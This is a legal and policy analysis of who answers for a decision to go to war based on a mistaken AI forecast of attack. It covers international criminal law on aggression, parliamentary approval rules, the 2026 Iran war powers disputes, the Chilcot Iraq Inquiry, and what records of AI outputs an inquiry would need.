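Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. Sincere belief in an AI forecast of attack can therefore defeat the charge, because the leader did not know the most important fact, that the neighbour had no plan to attack. A leader who used the forecast only as a pretext, without believing it, knew the facts and has no defence.

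Article 32 does not require a mistake of fact to be reasonable, although Scharf and Bazzy (2026) suggest in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that the question for someone who relied on faulty AI intelligence is whether their mistake was reasonable. On the wording of Article 32, the careless leader who approved the strike the same evening could be as innocent of aggression as the careful one. The carelessness would matter mainly as evidence, because judges may doubt that anyone truly believed a warning they had no good reason to trust. Deeks's standard for states does require the belief to be reasonable, so a state could be responsible for an unlawful war for which no individual was guilty.

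A sincere mistake about the law is no defence. Suppose the tool had predicted an attack in two years, and the leader had bombed the neighbour immediately. Most governments that have taken a position on such preventive force would consider it illegal even if the prediction was right. The leader would have known every relevant fact and been wrong only about what the law allows.

The invented case is harder because the warning was of an attack within a week. A judge who takes the German view of self-defence could say that the leader knew the facts that made the strike illegal, because the leader knew no attack had begun. But the Elements also require awareness of the facts that made the violation *manifest*. This strike was illegal beyond reasonable argument because the neighbour planned no attack, and the leader did not know that, so an acquittal seems more likely.

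### Doubt and deliberate ignorance

If the analysts had told the leader that the warning meant a 15 per cent chance of attack, a leader who struck anyway would be knowingly taking a risk rather than making a mistake about the neighbour. Lawyers call it recklessness when someone knowingly takes an unjustified risk.

Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, explains that Article 30 excludes recklessness, and that the ICC confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel. In 2014 the Court convicted Katanga as an accessory for his part in an attack on the village of Bogoro, for which he had supplied weapons. Scharf and Bazzy read the case more flexibly, as liability for knowingly joining a violent enterprise with foreseeable results, and think this liability could extend to people who use AI systems they know to be risky.

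Zamani's reading fits the text better. The provision used to convict Katanga requires an intentional contribution, made either to further a group's criminal purpose or with knowledge that the group intends to commit the crime. Knowing that a crime might happen is not enough. The provision would also be hard to apply to a cabinet that sincerely believed it was defending the country, because the cabinet would have no criminal intention that a contributor could know about.

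A prosecutor could avoid the problem of recklessness by arguing that the strength of the evidence is one of the relevant facts. If the law permits anticipatory self-defence only when a state is virtually certain of an attack, a leader who has been told that the probability is 15 per cent knows that the state does not meet this condition. No court has tested the argument. It would be much weaker at 82 per cent, because governments disagree about how certain a state must be.

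A leader may also deliberately avoid learning the truth, for instance by telling staff never to mention the tool's false alarms. Some national legal systems treat a person who does this as if they knew the truth. Article 30 does not, since it defines knowledge as awareness. Elsewhere the Statute holds civilian superiors liable if they "consciously disregarded" clear information about their subordinates' crimes, so its drafters could have used similar words in Article 30.

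A leader who asked about the tool's limits would also have learned only that the warning might be false. Deliberate ignorance therefore does not prove the crime by itself, but it can help to prove that the leader did not believe the warning, because a leader who wants to know whether an attack is coming does not usually forbid staff to say so. Judges might draw a similar conclusion from missing records.

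### Why command responsibility does not fill the gap

The law is stricter on superiors whose forces commit war crimes. Under Article 28, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a careless commander can be liable without having known about the crimes.

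Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt this rule to AI by treating decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train troops would become a duty to ensure that the system is properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to intervene would mean monitoring the system and stopping it when necessary. Since nobody can discipline software, investigators would look for the people at fault. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each with authority over part of the system.

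Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, analysts often spent only twenty seconds on each person flagged by the Lavender system, although up to 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. A rule that punished superiors for tolerating such brief checks would give them a strong reason to insist on better ones, but Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability.

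The proposal faces difficulties even for war crimes. Article 28 applies when subordinates commit crimes, but Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent, and a system without intent cannot commit a crime. Zamani adds that it is hard to say what commanders should have known about a system they do not understand. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) warns that courts may blame the nearest operator or commander. Some pilots faced this problem, known as the moral crumple zone, as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo knew of no prosecutions for war crimes involving AI targeting, so it remains unclear which approach courts will choose.

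Superior responsibility under Article 28 is also hard to apply to the decision to go to war. The head of government in the invented case gave the order rather than failing to restrain a subordinate, and a false forecast is not a crime that they should have prevented. Only leaders can commit aggression, so neither a program nor an analyst can be the subordinate who commits it. Article 28 might apply between two leaders, for example if a head of government learned that the defence minister was secretly preparing an invasion and did nothing. But extending liability to developers and procurement officers would conflict with the rule that only leaders can commit aggression.

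The comparison works better for automated self-defence, because a leader who leaves faulty armed vehicles at sea is in some ways like a commander who fails to control violent troops. Even so, the leader could be convicted of aggression only if he or she was aware that the vehicles would attack innocent ships in the ordinary course of events, not just that they might.

States could amend the Statute to cover reckless aggression. Electoral defeat is arguably too light a penalty for a leader who risks thousands of lives on an unchecked warning. But fear of prosecution might make leaders hesitate when an attack is real, and judges would assess the decision with hindsight. Limiting the offence to first strikes that a leader had days to consider would meet much of that objection. The amendment would still have to overcome the reluctance of governments, which took until 2010 to agree on the present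 definition.

### Which court could hear the case

| Court | What it would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, at the request of a member state or on the prosecutor's initiative | Both countries to be members, and jurisdiction over the attacking state's leaders | Governments can stay outside or opt out |
| ICC, at the request of the Security Council | A Council resolution | Any permanent member can veto it |
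| A court in the attacking state | A national law against aggression | The leader may still control the government |
| A court in the neighbouring state | A national law that covers foreign leaders | Immunity, and the difficulty of arresting the accused |

The ICC has much narrower power over aggression than over other crimes. If either the attacking or the attacked state is not a member, the Court can act only at the Security Council's request. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, so the Court could not try anyone for aggression over the 2026 attack on Iran unless the Council asked it to, and the United States could veto the request.

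According to ICC Forum, member states also disagree about whether leaders of a member state that never ratified the aggression amendments are automatically exempt from the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, or exempt only if the state formally opts out. The 2017 decision that activated this jurisdiction adopted the automatic exemption, while affirming that the judges are independent.

A review in July 2025 did not remove these limits. The Nuremberg Academy reports that Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed giving the Court the same jurisdiction over aggression as over genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The change would have let the Court act whenever the victim state was a member, even if the attacker was not. Member states did not adopt the amendment. They adopted a resolution by consensus that reaffirmed their general commitment, and agreed to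 return to the subject in 2029.

The gap became obvious when Russia, which is not a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Gordon's *Charging Aggression as a Crime against Humanity?* revisits a proposal to prosecute illegal wars as crimes against humanity. That would help little in the invented case, because such crimes involve an attack directed against civilians, and a mistaken strike on missile sites is not one.

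Holding office gives no immunity before the ICC, but a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister is immune from prosecution in other countries' courts. Former leaders keep immunity for official acts, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers aggression. The neighbour would therefore have to wait until the leader left office to prosecute, and the court might still rule that the leader was immune.

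The courts of a leader's own country do not face this obstacle. The handbook sent with Fernández de Gurmendi's letter lists about 30 countries that had made aggression a crime before the Kampala conference, and argues that such laws deter a country's own leaders. Russia is on the list, which shows that such a law may achieve little while the people who broke it remain in power. The Kampala amendments do not require any state to pass such a law.

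In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. It offers a way around the ICC's limits for that war only. Its prosecutor may investigate a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister, but the case cannot go ahead until that person leaves office or their state waives immunity.

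## Who must approve the use of force, and what they must be told

A criminal trial comes years after a war begins, if it comes at all. Approval rules make named people answer for the decision to use force before anyone carries it out, or at least soon afterwards. Democracies differ widely in how much they require, as four examples show.

| Country | Who decides on force abroad | Who must be told, and when | If the government breaks the rule |
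|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, though only Congress can declare war | Congress, in writing, within 48 hours | Congress can vote to end the fighting, but the president can veto a binding measure |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister and cabinet | The House of Commons, by convention beforehand, except in an emergency | Political consequences only |
| Germany | The government, with the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house | The Bundestag, beforehand, unless danger is imminent | The Constitutional Court can rule against the government |
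| Australia | The prime minister and senior ministers | Parliament, afterwards, as a matter of policy | Political consequences only |

### Britain, Germany and Australia

British governments use force under powers that once belonged to the monarch. In 2011 the Cabinet Manual, the government's handbook, acknowledged a convention that the Commons should have a chance to debate military action before it begins. Two years later the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion preparing for strikes on Syria, and David Cameron's government dropped the plan. In 2018 Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria without asking the Commons, and faced criticism but no penalty. The convention restrains a prime minister who expects political damage from ignoring it.

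Germany's rule is much stricter. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994 that armed operations abroad need the Bundestag's prior consent, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government must state the operation's legal basis, area, maximum number of troops, capabilities, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or refuse the request but cannot amend it, and can withdraw its consent later. If danger is imminent, the government may act first and seek consent afterwards, but the court held in 2015 that judges can review whether the danger was imminent. In 2008 the court ruled that the government had broken the consent rule in 2003, when German crews flew on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey without a vote. Separate rules apply if Germany is attacked.

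Australian law does not require Parliament to vote on the use of force. In 2023 a parliamentary committee recommended leaving the decision with ministers, but asked them to publish a written statement of an operation's objectives and legal basis and to let Parliament debate it. The government agreed. A later government could easily abandon the practice.

### The American rules

The US Constitution divides the power to use force between Congress and the president without settling how far a president may go alone. The executive branch has claimed more and more power to act alone under presidents of both parties, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel holds that the president may use force without Congress if it serves the national interest and does not amount to "war in the constitutional sense", which depends on the expected nature, scope and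 duration of the fighting. The rest of the executive branch treats the office's advice as binding, according to Just Security. Jack Goldsmith, who once ran the office, calls its opinions on force "promiscuously permissive" in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*.

The office's test concerns American law. Brookings reports the administration's position that the president may act even when that is inconsistent with international law. This position goes back to a 1989 opinion that the UN Charter does not by itself limit the president's constitutional powers. The office could therefore approve a strike that *jus ad bellum* forbids.

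Congress tried to regain some control with the War Powers Resolution of 1973. Within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities without a declaration of war, the president must report to Congress the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration. The forces must leave within 60 days of the report unless Congress has authorised the war or the president needs up to 30 more days to withdraw them safely. Congress can also order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, a vote of both chambers that does not go to the president for signature.

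In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by votes that bypass the president. According to Just Security, lawyers therefore widely regard the concurrent resolution as unconstitutional. A joint resolution would bind the president, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A president who has already started a war can therefore continue it with the support of just over a third of one chamber, even though the Constitution requires a majority to authorise a war.

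### The war on Iran

No published account shows that an AI forecast informed the decision to attack Iran on 28 February 2026. The war is still a test of the approval rules that would apply if leaders relied on such a forecast.

Congress did not vote on the Iran strikes beforehand. Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the "Gang of Eight", the small group of congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump justifies Iran attack as Congress and others raise objections* (2026). One of them, the Democrat Jim Himes, said everything he had heard before and after the strikes pointed to "a war of choice".

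President Trump's report reached Congress on 2 March, within the time limit. In the letter, published by the White House (2026), he cited Iran's support for terrorism, its missiles and its pursuit of nuclear weapons, and wrote that the threat had become "untenable" despite diplomacy. He claimed authority as commander-in-chief and chief executive. He said the strikes were precise and involved no ground troops, which fits the Office of Legal Counsel's test for an operation short of war, but wrote that nobody could yet know the operation's full scope and duration. The letter gives no evidence that Iran had been about to attack, although Trump had told the public that it posed "imminent threats". It also does not explain why he had not asked Congress first, as Manes (2026) points out in *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*. The Senate Republican leader's office (2026) defended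 him by listing operations that presidents of both parties had ordered without a vote.

Almost two months into the war, the U.S. State Department published a fuller legal case, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). In it, the department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued that the attack was the latest round of an existing armed conflict and that the United States was defending both itself and Israel. The department posted the statement on its website without sending it to the media, according to The Straits Times' *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* objects that the existence of a conflict does not show who unlawfully started it, and notes that Rubinstein no longer relied on an imminent Iranian attack. If Congress had approved the war in March because of an imminent threat,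 its approval would have rested on an argument that the government had stopped making by April.

The 60-day limit fell on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities "have terminated", on the grounds that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. The White House described the letter as part of keeping Congress informed. Ten days earlier, the State Department had argued that the conflict was still going on. Thirty-eight senators rejected Trump's claim in a letter published by Sen. Tim Kaine's office (2026). They wrote that both sides had fired since the ceasefire, and that the American blockade of Iranian ports, enforced by 20 warships and over 200 aircraft, was itself an act of war. When the United States resumed its attacks in July, the administration said that a new conflict had begun and that it had another 60 days, according to Common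 Dreams' *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution*. If a president can stop and restart the clock by describing the fighting differently, he can control when the limit applies.

Opposition in Congress grew slowly. In early March the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a measure to restrain the president (JURIST, *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran*, 2026), and the House rejected another by 219 to 212 (Axios, *House rejects Iran war powers measure*, 2026). By 16 April the margin in the House was one vote (Associated Press, 2026). On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed, directing Trump to remove American forces from the hostilities.

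DeCamp (2026) writes in *Rep. Massie Joins Democrats in Attempt To Sue White House* that Congress had never before passed such a resolution to end an unauthorised war. The resolution's sponsor, Gregory Meeks, insisted to Defense One (2026) that it was binding, but Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) describes it as not legally binding. Trump ignored it. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers but Senate backs him* that the House voted again to stop the war on 23 July, and the Senate blocked a similar measure within hours.

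The latest Iran war powers resolution failed in the Senate on 19 November, by 51 votes to 48, even though voters had just punished Republicans partly because of the war. One Republican who had supported an earlier resolution said he changed his vote because the measure was "just a statement from Congress", according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. Those totals are short of the 67 and 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes.

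*Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*, by Murray, reports that Senator Tim Kaine, who has led the Democrats' efforts, is considering using the budget instead. Congress has a stronger position on funding, because the president can veto a ban on spending but cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has refused to provide. But a fight over funding can also hold up the rest of the government's budget.

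NIAC Action, an Iranian-American group, sued on 24 September for a declaration that the war is unconstitutional. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* notes that judges have usually dismissed such cases because they consider war powers a political question or because the claimants could not show a concrete injury caused by the government.

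### How a forecast could get round approval

AI advice could weaken approval rules because those rules have exceptions for emergencies. Leaders can use the same warning to claim anticipatory self-defence and to argue that there is no time to consult anyone. In the invented case, a British prime minister might cite the forecast to justify striking without a debate, and a German government might cite it as proof that danger was imminent. German judges could later examine whether the danger was imminent, while British voters would have to rely on whatever their government chose to publish.

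A forecast of an attack within a week does not in itself justify an emergency exception to a parliamentary vote, since a parliament can meet within days. The exception makes more sense for an attack that is under way or hours away. A government that invokes it because of a model's output should have to explain separately why it had to fight and why it could not wait for a vote.

With automated self-defence, any meaningful vote must come before deployment. In her policy brief for Erskine's project, Ashley Deeks recommends that senior leaders give clear instructions on whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and by what standards. In Germany's procedure, the obvious place for such a decision is the request for consent, which must already describe the capabilities of the forces involved.

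### What Deeks proposes

Deeks discusses the problem of legislative control in a 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, and the inner one is the AI system, whose reasoning even its developers may be unable to trace. Together they make it hard for Congress to know what to investigate. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel's 2025 review of the book, explains that legislators might not learn, for example, that officials had used AI to produce a key intelligence report.

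According to Patel, Deeks proposes a framework statute, a law that would set conditions for high-risk uses of AI in national security. Agencies would have to report those uses as they now report covert action and risky offensive cyber operations. Congress would receive notice of certain decisions involving AI, as under the War Powers Resolution, and a joint congressional committee would specialise in the subject. In a March 2026 talk described by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks added that a statute could require the president to approve high-risk uses. She concentrates on procedure because politicians who disagree about which tools the government should have may still agree on how it should approve them.

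The law on covert action is a useful model. The president must sign a written finding that an operation is necessary, so nobody can later claim that it went ahead without the president's knowledge. The president must normally report the operation to the congressional intelligence committees before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may report it only to the Gang of Eight, a group of senior members of Congress.

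Deeks's statute might still not cover the invented case. In a podcast about her book *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she describes high-risk AI mainly as tools that can kill people or lead to their detention, but she also worries about cyber tools that could start a conflict. She mentions intelligence analysis as a use outside those groups. A model that forecasts attacks doesn't kill anyone by itself, but a mistaken forecast could contribute to more deaths than a faulty weapon. A statute meant to protect the decision to go to war would need to name forecasting tools.

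Congress has not enacted her framework. The annual US defence law for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. This requirement covers some automated self-defence but not forecasts. The Five AIs Act, a bill Deeks cites in her policy brief, concerns cooperation on AI among the United States and four close intelligence partners, and would give legislators no role in approving a particular use. The war powers measures of 2026 addressed whether the fighting should continue, not how officials assess a threat. An October 2024 presidential memorandum comes somewhat closer. As Patel described it in 2025, agencies must keep annual inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, but need not publish them.

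Patel doubts that the existing models would transfer easily to AI. Reports on covert action concern separate operations, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce an enormous number of results. Congress would have to decide which results it wanted to hear about, and its members might lack the expertise to judge them. These problems are serious for supervising AI in general, but smaller for the decision to use force, because that decision is rare and identifiable enough for the law to require its disclosure.

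### Disclosure, legal advice and signatures

| Mechanism | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| American 48-hour report | Exists | The grounds and authority for force, with no duty to mention AI |
| German request for consent | Exists | The legal basis and details of an operation, with no specific duty to mention AI |
| Signed presidential finding | Exists for covert action | The necessity of a particular operation |
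| Framework statute on high-risk AI | Proposed by Deeks | Conditions, presidential approval and reports to Congress |
| Supplementary responsibilities of restraint | Proposed by Erskine | Whether, when and how leaders may use AI in judging whether to fight |
| AI statement attached to the case for war | Only possible | A model's part in the case, its errors and any dissent |
| Legal advice that identifies facts taken from a model | Only possible | Which legal conclusions depend on a forecast |
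| Personal certification by the minister and chief of defence | Only possible | What each of them read, asked and concluded |

A duty to disclose every use of AI would soon become useless. Intelligence services already use software to translate, search and draft, so every case for war would carry the same sentence admitting it. A better threshold is whether the case would change without the model. If removing its output would remove or seriously weaken a factual claim on which the legal argument depends, the government should have to disclose:

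- which claim depends on the model, and what other evidence supports it independently;
- the tool's detection and false-alarm rates, including its record in earlier crises;
- the base rate behind any stated probability, and the result under other reasonable assumptions;
- the assessments of analysts who disagreed, in their own words.

In the invented case, the government would have to tell legislators that the chance of attack could be 15 per cent or 82 per cent, depending on the base rate. Legislators would also read the argument that the neighbour was holding an exercise. They might still approve the strike, but they would do so knowing it was a gamble, and would share responsibility for it. A legislator who votes after hearing only that there is "reliable intelligence" is less responsible for the decision, but is still responsible for not asking what that meant.

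Written legal advice could serve a similar purpose inside the government. Deeks warns that lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind national security algorithms, especially when contractors train them. Even a lawyer who cannot trace the data can write that the strike would be lawful only if an attack is imminent, that the prediction of an attack comes from a particular model, and that nobody has confirmed it by other means. The minister then knows that the legal conclusion is no more reliable than the model's forecast.

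In March 2003 Britain's Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, asked Tony Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches of its UN obligations, because his advice on whether the invasion was lawful depended on it. Blair's office replied that it was Blair's "unequivocal view" that Iraq had done so. The reply included no intelligence, and the Iraq Inquiry later found the basis for that view unclear. The cabinet did not see Goldsmith's longer advice, in which he had expressed more doubt. To be useful, a leader's certificate of the facts would have to include the evidence, and the legal advice would have to reach everyone who shares the decision.

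American legislators have a similar complaint about Iran. Kaine told Rubio at a hearing in June that the administration had let Congress see the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions on its boat strikes and its operation in Venezuela, but not the one on Iran. Rubio answered that the office had provided its legal rationale and promised to ask about the opinion itself, according to Mediaite's *Tim Kaine Tussles With Marco Rubio Over Iran War Justification*. Kaine wanted to know whether the opinion rested on factual assumptions, such as a war lasting two days. An AI forecast would be that kind of assumption, and a summary of the legal reasoning could easily leave it out.

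Personal certification would go further than any signatures exchanged within the chain of command, because the legislature would receive it. The minister of defence would certify that he or she had read the dissenting assessments and asked how often the tool had been wrong. The chief of defence would certify how far the military recommendation depended on the forecast.

A certificate could later serve as evidence in court. A sincere mistake of fact can defeat a charge of aggression, but a minister who had signed a page giving the chance of attack as 15 per cent could hardly claim to have believed an attack was certain. That would encourage honest ministers to read carefully, but it might lead others to keep unwelcome figures off the page. The dissenting analysts should therefore write their part themselves and have a right to send it to the legislature's intelligence committee.

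Every such duty needs a consequence for failing to meet it. The War Powers Resolution shows that a deadline achieves little when the executive can dispute the meaning of "hostilities" and nobody can make it comply. A legislature could instead fund the first days of an operation and release more money only after it had received the AI statement and the certificates. If any of these were missing, the funding would stop without a new bill that the president could veto. As with the oversight body's checks, a response to an attack that has already begun should be exempt.

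### Secrecy, speed, deference and routine

Legislators need to know the tool's record more than its method, and they can be told both in closed session. Governments will object to wider disclosure because a neighbour that knew which signals a model relied on could hide or fake them. The briefing of the Gang of Eight shows that an administration can share plans with a few legislators. But the group is too small to approve a war for everyone else, and its members cannot freely repeat secret evidence to their colleagues. A specialist committee with its own technical staff would be better placed to test the claims, and could then tell the full chamber whether the public case matched the secret one.

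Some of the secrecy also proves unnecessary. Executive Functions reports that the Justice Department published a redacted version of its 22-page opinion on the Venezuela operation. Patel points out that the government has also released redacted rulings of the secret court that supervises foreign surveillance, and that these gave the public a much better idea of how the surveillance programmes work.

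The need for speed is a stronger objection to requiring approval when a state is about to be attacked. A public debate could also warn the adversary and lead it to strike first. But a state planning a first strike usually has some time. The United States had threatened Iran for weeks before the attack, so a closed hearing would have taken away little of the surprise. A committee could also examine the AI tool in peacetime, as an oversight body would.

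Legislators may defer to the executive no matter how much they are told. Most votes on Iran followed party lines, and Patel reports Deeks's concern that Congress may have little interest in supervising AI because both parties see it as essential to competition with China. A precise probability could make deference worse, since few politicians would want to explain after an attack why they had ignored a warning that it was 82 per cent likely. Showing the range of estimates and the dissent would give members who have doubts something to cite. It cannot make them willing to vote against the government, but legislators do sometimes refuse a request to use force, as the Commons did over Syria in 2013.

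Signing certificates can also become routine. Trump's letter of 2 March met the deadline, but much of it could have described almost any year of hostility with Iran. If ministers only had to tick boxes on a form, their certificates would soon be just as generic. They should therefore have to write down the strongest reason for thinking the forecast wrong, and why they rejected it. A speechwriter could draft that answer too, but the minister would have to defend it at a hearing alongside the analyst who disagreed.

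## Records and inquiries after the decision

A minister may have to defend a certificate at a hearing before anyone knows whether the forecast behind it was right. Somebody must later compare the certificate with the papers to find out whether the minister told the truth. Britain made this kind of comparison when it examined its 2003 decision to invade Iraq. AI played no part in that decision, so the report of the Iraq Inquiry (2016) gives a baseline for what investigators can establish about leaders who relied on mistaken intelligence, and for what happens to those leaders afterwards.

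### Access to the papers

Gordon Brown, then prime minister, announced the Iraq Inquiry in 2009. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, chaired it, and its members were privy counsellors, who can receive secret information in confidence. They studied over 150,000 documents written at the time of the events, according to The National Archives' *The Iraq Inquiry*. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Chilcot told MPs that they had also heard from more than 150 witnesses.

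The inquiry could read secret papers more easily than it could publish them. The Cabinet Office's *Iraq Inquiry information sharing protocol* contains the rules that the government and the inquiry agreed for sensitive material. They then had to negotiate the release of each batch that the inquiry wanted to quote, a process described in BBC News' *Iraq Inquiry report to be delayed until summer of 2012*. The report came out in July 2016, four years after the date in that headline and thirteen years after the invasion.

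The Iraq Inquiry disclosed material that governments rarely make public. It published the records of five cabinet discussions and quoted a private note of July 2002 in which Tony Blair told President George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". Only Blair's own officials saw the note before he sent it. The foreign secretary received a copy afterwards, but the defence secretary did not.

Even so, the papers were incomplete. Blair made most pre-war decisions with one or two ministers and a few officials, and some of their meetings had no minutes. Iraq came up at 26 cabinet meetings in the year before the invasion, but ministers discussed the policy in substance at only five.

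### Findings on intelligence and legal advice

In September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, based on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. Blair wrote in the foreword that this intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. The committee had judged that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents, and the dossier's main text did not say that Iraq was still making weapons.

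Experts on the defence intelligence staff had questioned the certainty of some judgements in the dossier. Two of them put their reservations in writing, but the inquiry found no evidence that the rest of the Joint Intelligence Committee knew about this. It also found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text, and it did not dispute that Blair believed what he wrote.

The more basic failure was that neither the intelligence committee nor the policy-makers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. Analysts assumed that Iraq would behave as it had in the past, and treated its denials as further deceit. Nobody formally reassessed the evidence in early 2003, when weapons inspectors began to report better cooperation. Erskine fears that AI will make judgements about war more certain and reduce them to a single view, but British officials made that kind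 of judgement about Iraq without AI. An inquiry into a future war therefore could not blame an AI tool for officials' overconfidence merely because they had used one.

The inquiry concluded that the war was not a last resort, because diplomatic options remained, and called the way the government settled on a legal basis "far from satisfactory". It did not rule on whether the war was legal. In December 2002 officials formally asked the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, for advice but told him not to give it yet. He gave his formal advice on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion. He wrote that a second Security Council resolution was the safest course, and that there was a "reasonable case" for going ahead without one, but he was not confident that a court would accept it.

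The head of the armed forces and the civil service's senior lawyer then asked for a clear answer, since their staff would carry out the war. On 13 March Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that force would be lawful. Four days later the cabinet received only a short statement of that conclusion. None of the ministers who had read the longer advice asked why his view had changed.

### What followed for those involved

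The inquiry could criticise people but not punish them. In late 2016 MPs voted 439 to 70 against having a committee compare Blair's public statements with his private correspondence with Bush, according to Josh May's *SNP motion on investigating Tony Blair over Iraq defeated* (2016). The Conservative government opposed the idea. Labour's spokesman warned against making Blair a "scapegoat", BBC News reports in *MPs reject Tony Blair Iraq investigation*.

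The Iraqi general Abdel Waheed Shannan al Rabbat also failed to bring a private prosecution for aggression against Blair, Goldsmith and the former foreign secretary Jack Straw. A district judge refused to summon the three men, and al Rabbat then turned to the High Court (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2017), which refused to let him challenge the decision. Britain's highest court had held in 2006 that English law contains no crime of aggression, and the Law Gazette reports that the High Court judges saw no prospect of the Supreme Court changing that.

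The main results were changes in procedure, some made before the report. Since 2010 a National Security Council of ministers has met regularly with military and intelligence chiefs. The Joint Intelligence Committee now rates its confidence in its assessments, according to the National Security Adviser's *Learning Lessons from the Iraq Inquiry* (2017). The Attorney General became a full member of the council in April 2016. Any summary of the government law officers' written advice that goes to ministers must have the full text attached, a rule that would have given the cabinet of March 2003 much more to question.

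MPs proposed a stronger safeguard that would let senior officials demand a written order from any minister, including the prime minister, who bypassed the proper procedure. Officials can already do this when they think a minister is misusing public money. The government rejected the proposal, saying such orders could create antagonism between officials and the prime minister. Its reply is printed in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot inquiry*. *Chilcot lessons* (Smulian, 2018) reports that MPs repeated the proposal in May 2018. A rule letting leaders use a suspended AI tool only if they overrule its supervisors in writing would probably meet the same objection.

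Ministers also kept control over future inquiries. The committee wanted Parliament to vote on an inquiry's terms, timetable and budget, but the government refused, saying it sometimes has to set up inquiries quickly. A government that starts a war by mistake can therefore decide whether anyone investigates it and what questions they may ask, unless MPs force it to act.

Blair and his colleagues had to explain themselves in public, and historians have a detailed account of what they did. That is a real form of accountability, but it came late, and the consequences for them were mainly reputational.

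### What a usable record would hold

Suppose an AI model, rather than a committee, had produced the assessment that Iraq was still making weapons. Software can store each output and when it was produced, so investigators would have a more exact record than minutes or memories provide. But the model's developers may be unable to explain why it gave Iraq's denials so little weight, whereas investigators could ask a human analyst why she dismissed them.

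Current language models can write out steps of reasoning, and a government can store those as well. The written steps are useful leads, but they may omit something that influenced the answer, so an inquiry should check them against other evidence, as it would a minister's memoirs.

Investigators can also rerun a model's judgement, which they cannot do with a cabinet's. If the government had kept the same model version and inputs, investigators could remove one intelligence report and see whether the warning disappeared. They would have to repeat each test many times, because the same request can produce different answers. The tests would show what the output depended on, even if nobody could explain how the model works internally.

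All of this depends on what officials keep at the time. In the invented case, a usable record would contain at least the following.

| Item | What to keep | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and its settings | Whether the tool had the fault at the time or acquired it in a later update |
| Inputs | Each report, image and data set, with its source and date | Whether the information was false, out of date or planted |
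| Prompts | The full wording of every request, including abandoned attempts | Whether somebody kept asking until the tool predicted an attack |
| Output | The complete text, before anyone edited it | What later summaries left out |
| Stated uncertainty | The probability, the base rate and the known error rates | Where in the chain a probability became a certainty |
| Readers | Who received which version, and when | Who could have questioned it before the strike |
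| Dissent | Objections in their authors' own words, with any replies | Whether anyone considered an exercise or a bluff |

In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan recommends that records of inputs and decisions be tamper-resistant, and that a system's logs name the people responsible at each stage, from collecting data to reviewing an operation afterwards. Investigators could then trace a fault to its source years later. Khachatryan is writing about targeting, where one system may produce thousands of outputs. Decisions to start a war are so rare that a government could keep far more information about each of them.

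The meeting where leaders discuss the forecast needs minutes as full as the software's log. The log can show that the minister opened the forecast at nine in the evening, but not whether the minister read it or believed it, which a criminal court would need to know. If the software stores everything and the meeting has no minutes, investigators would see the machine's contribution in great detail and the leader's hardly at all, making it easier to present the decision as the machine's.

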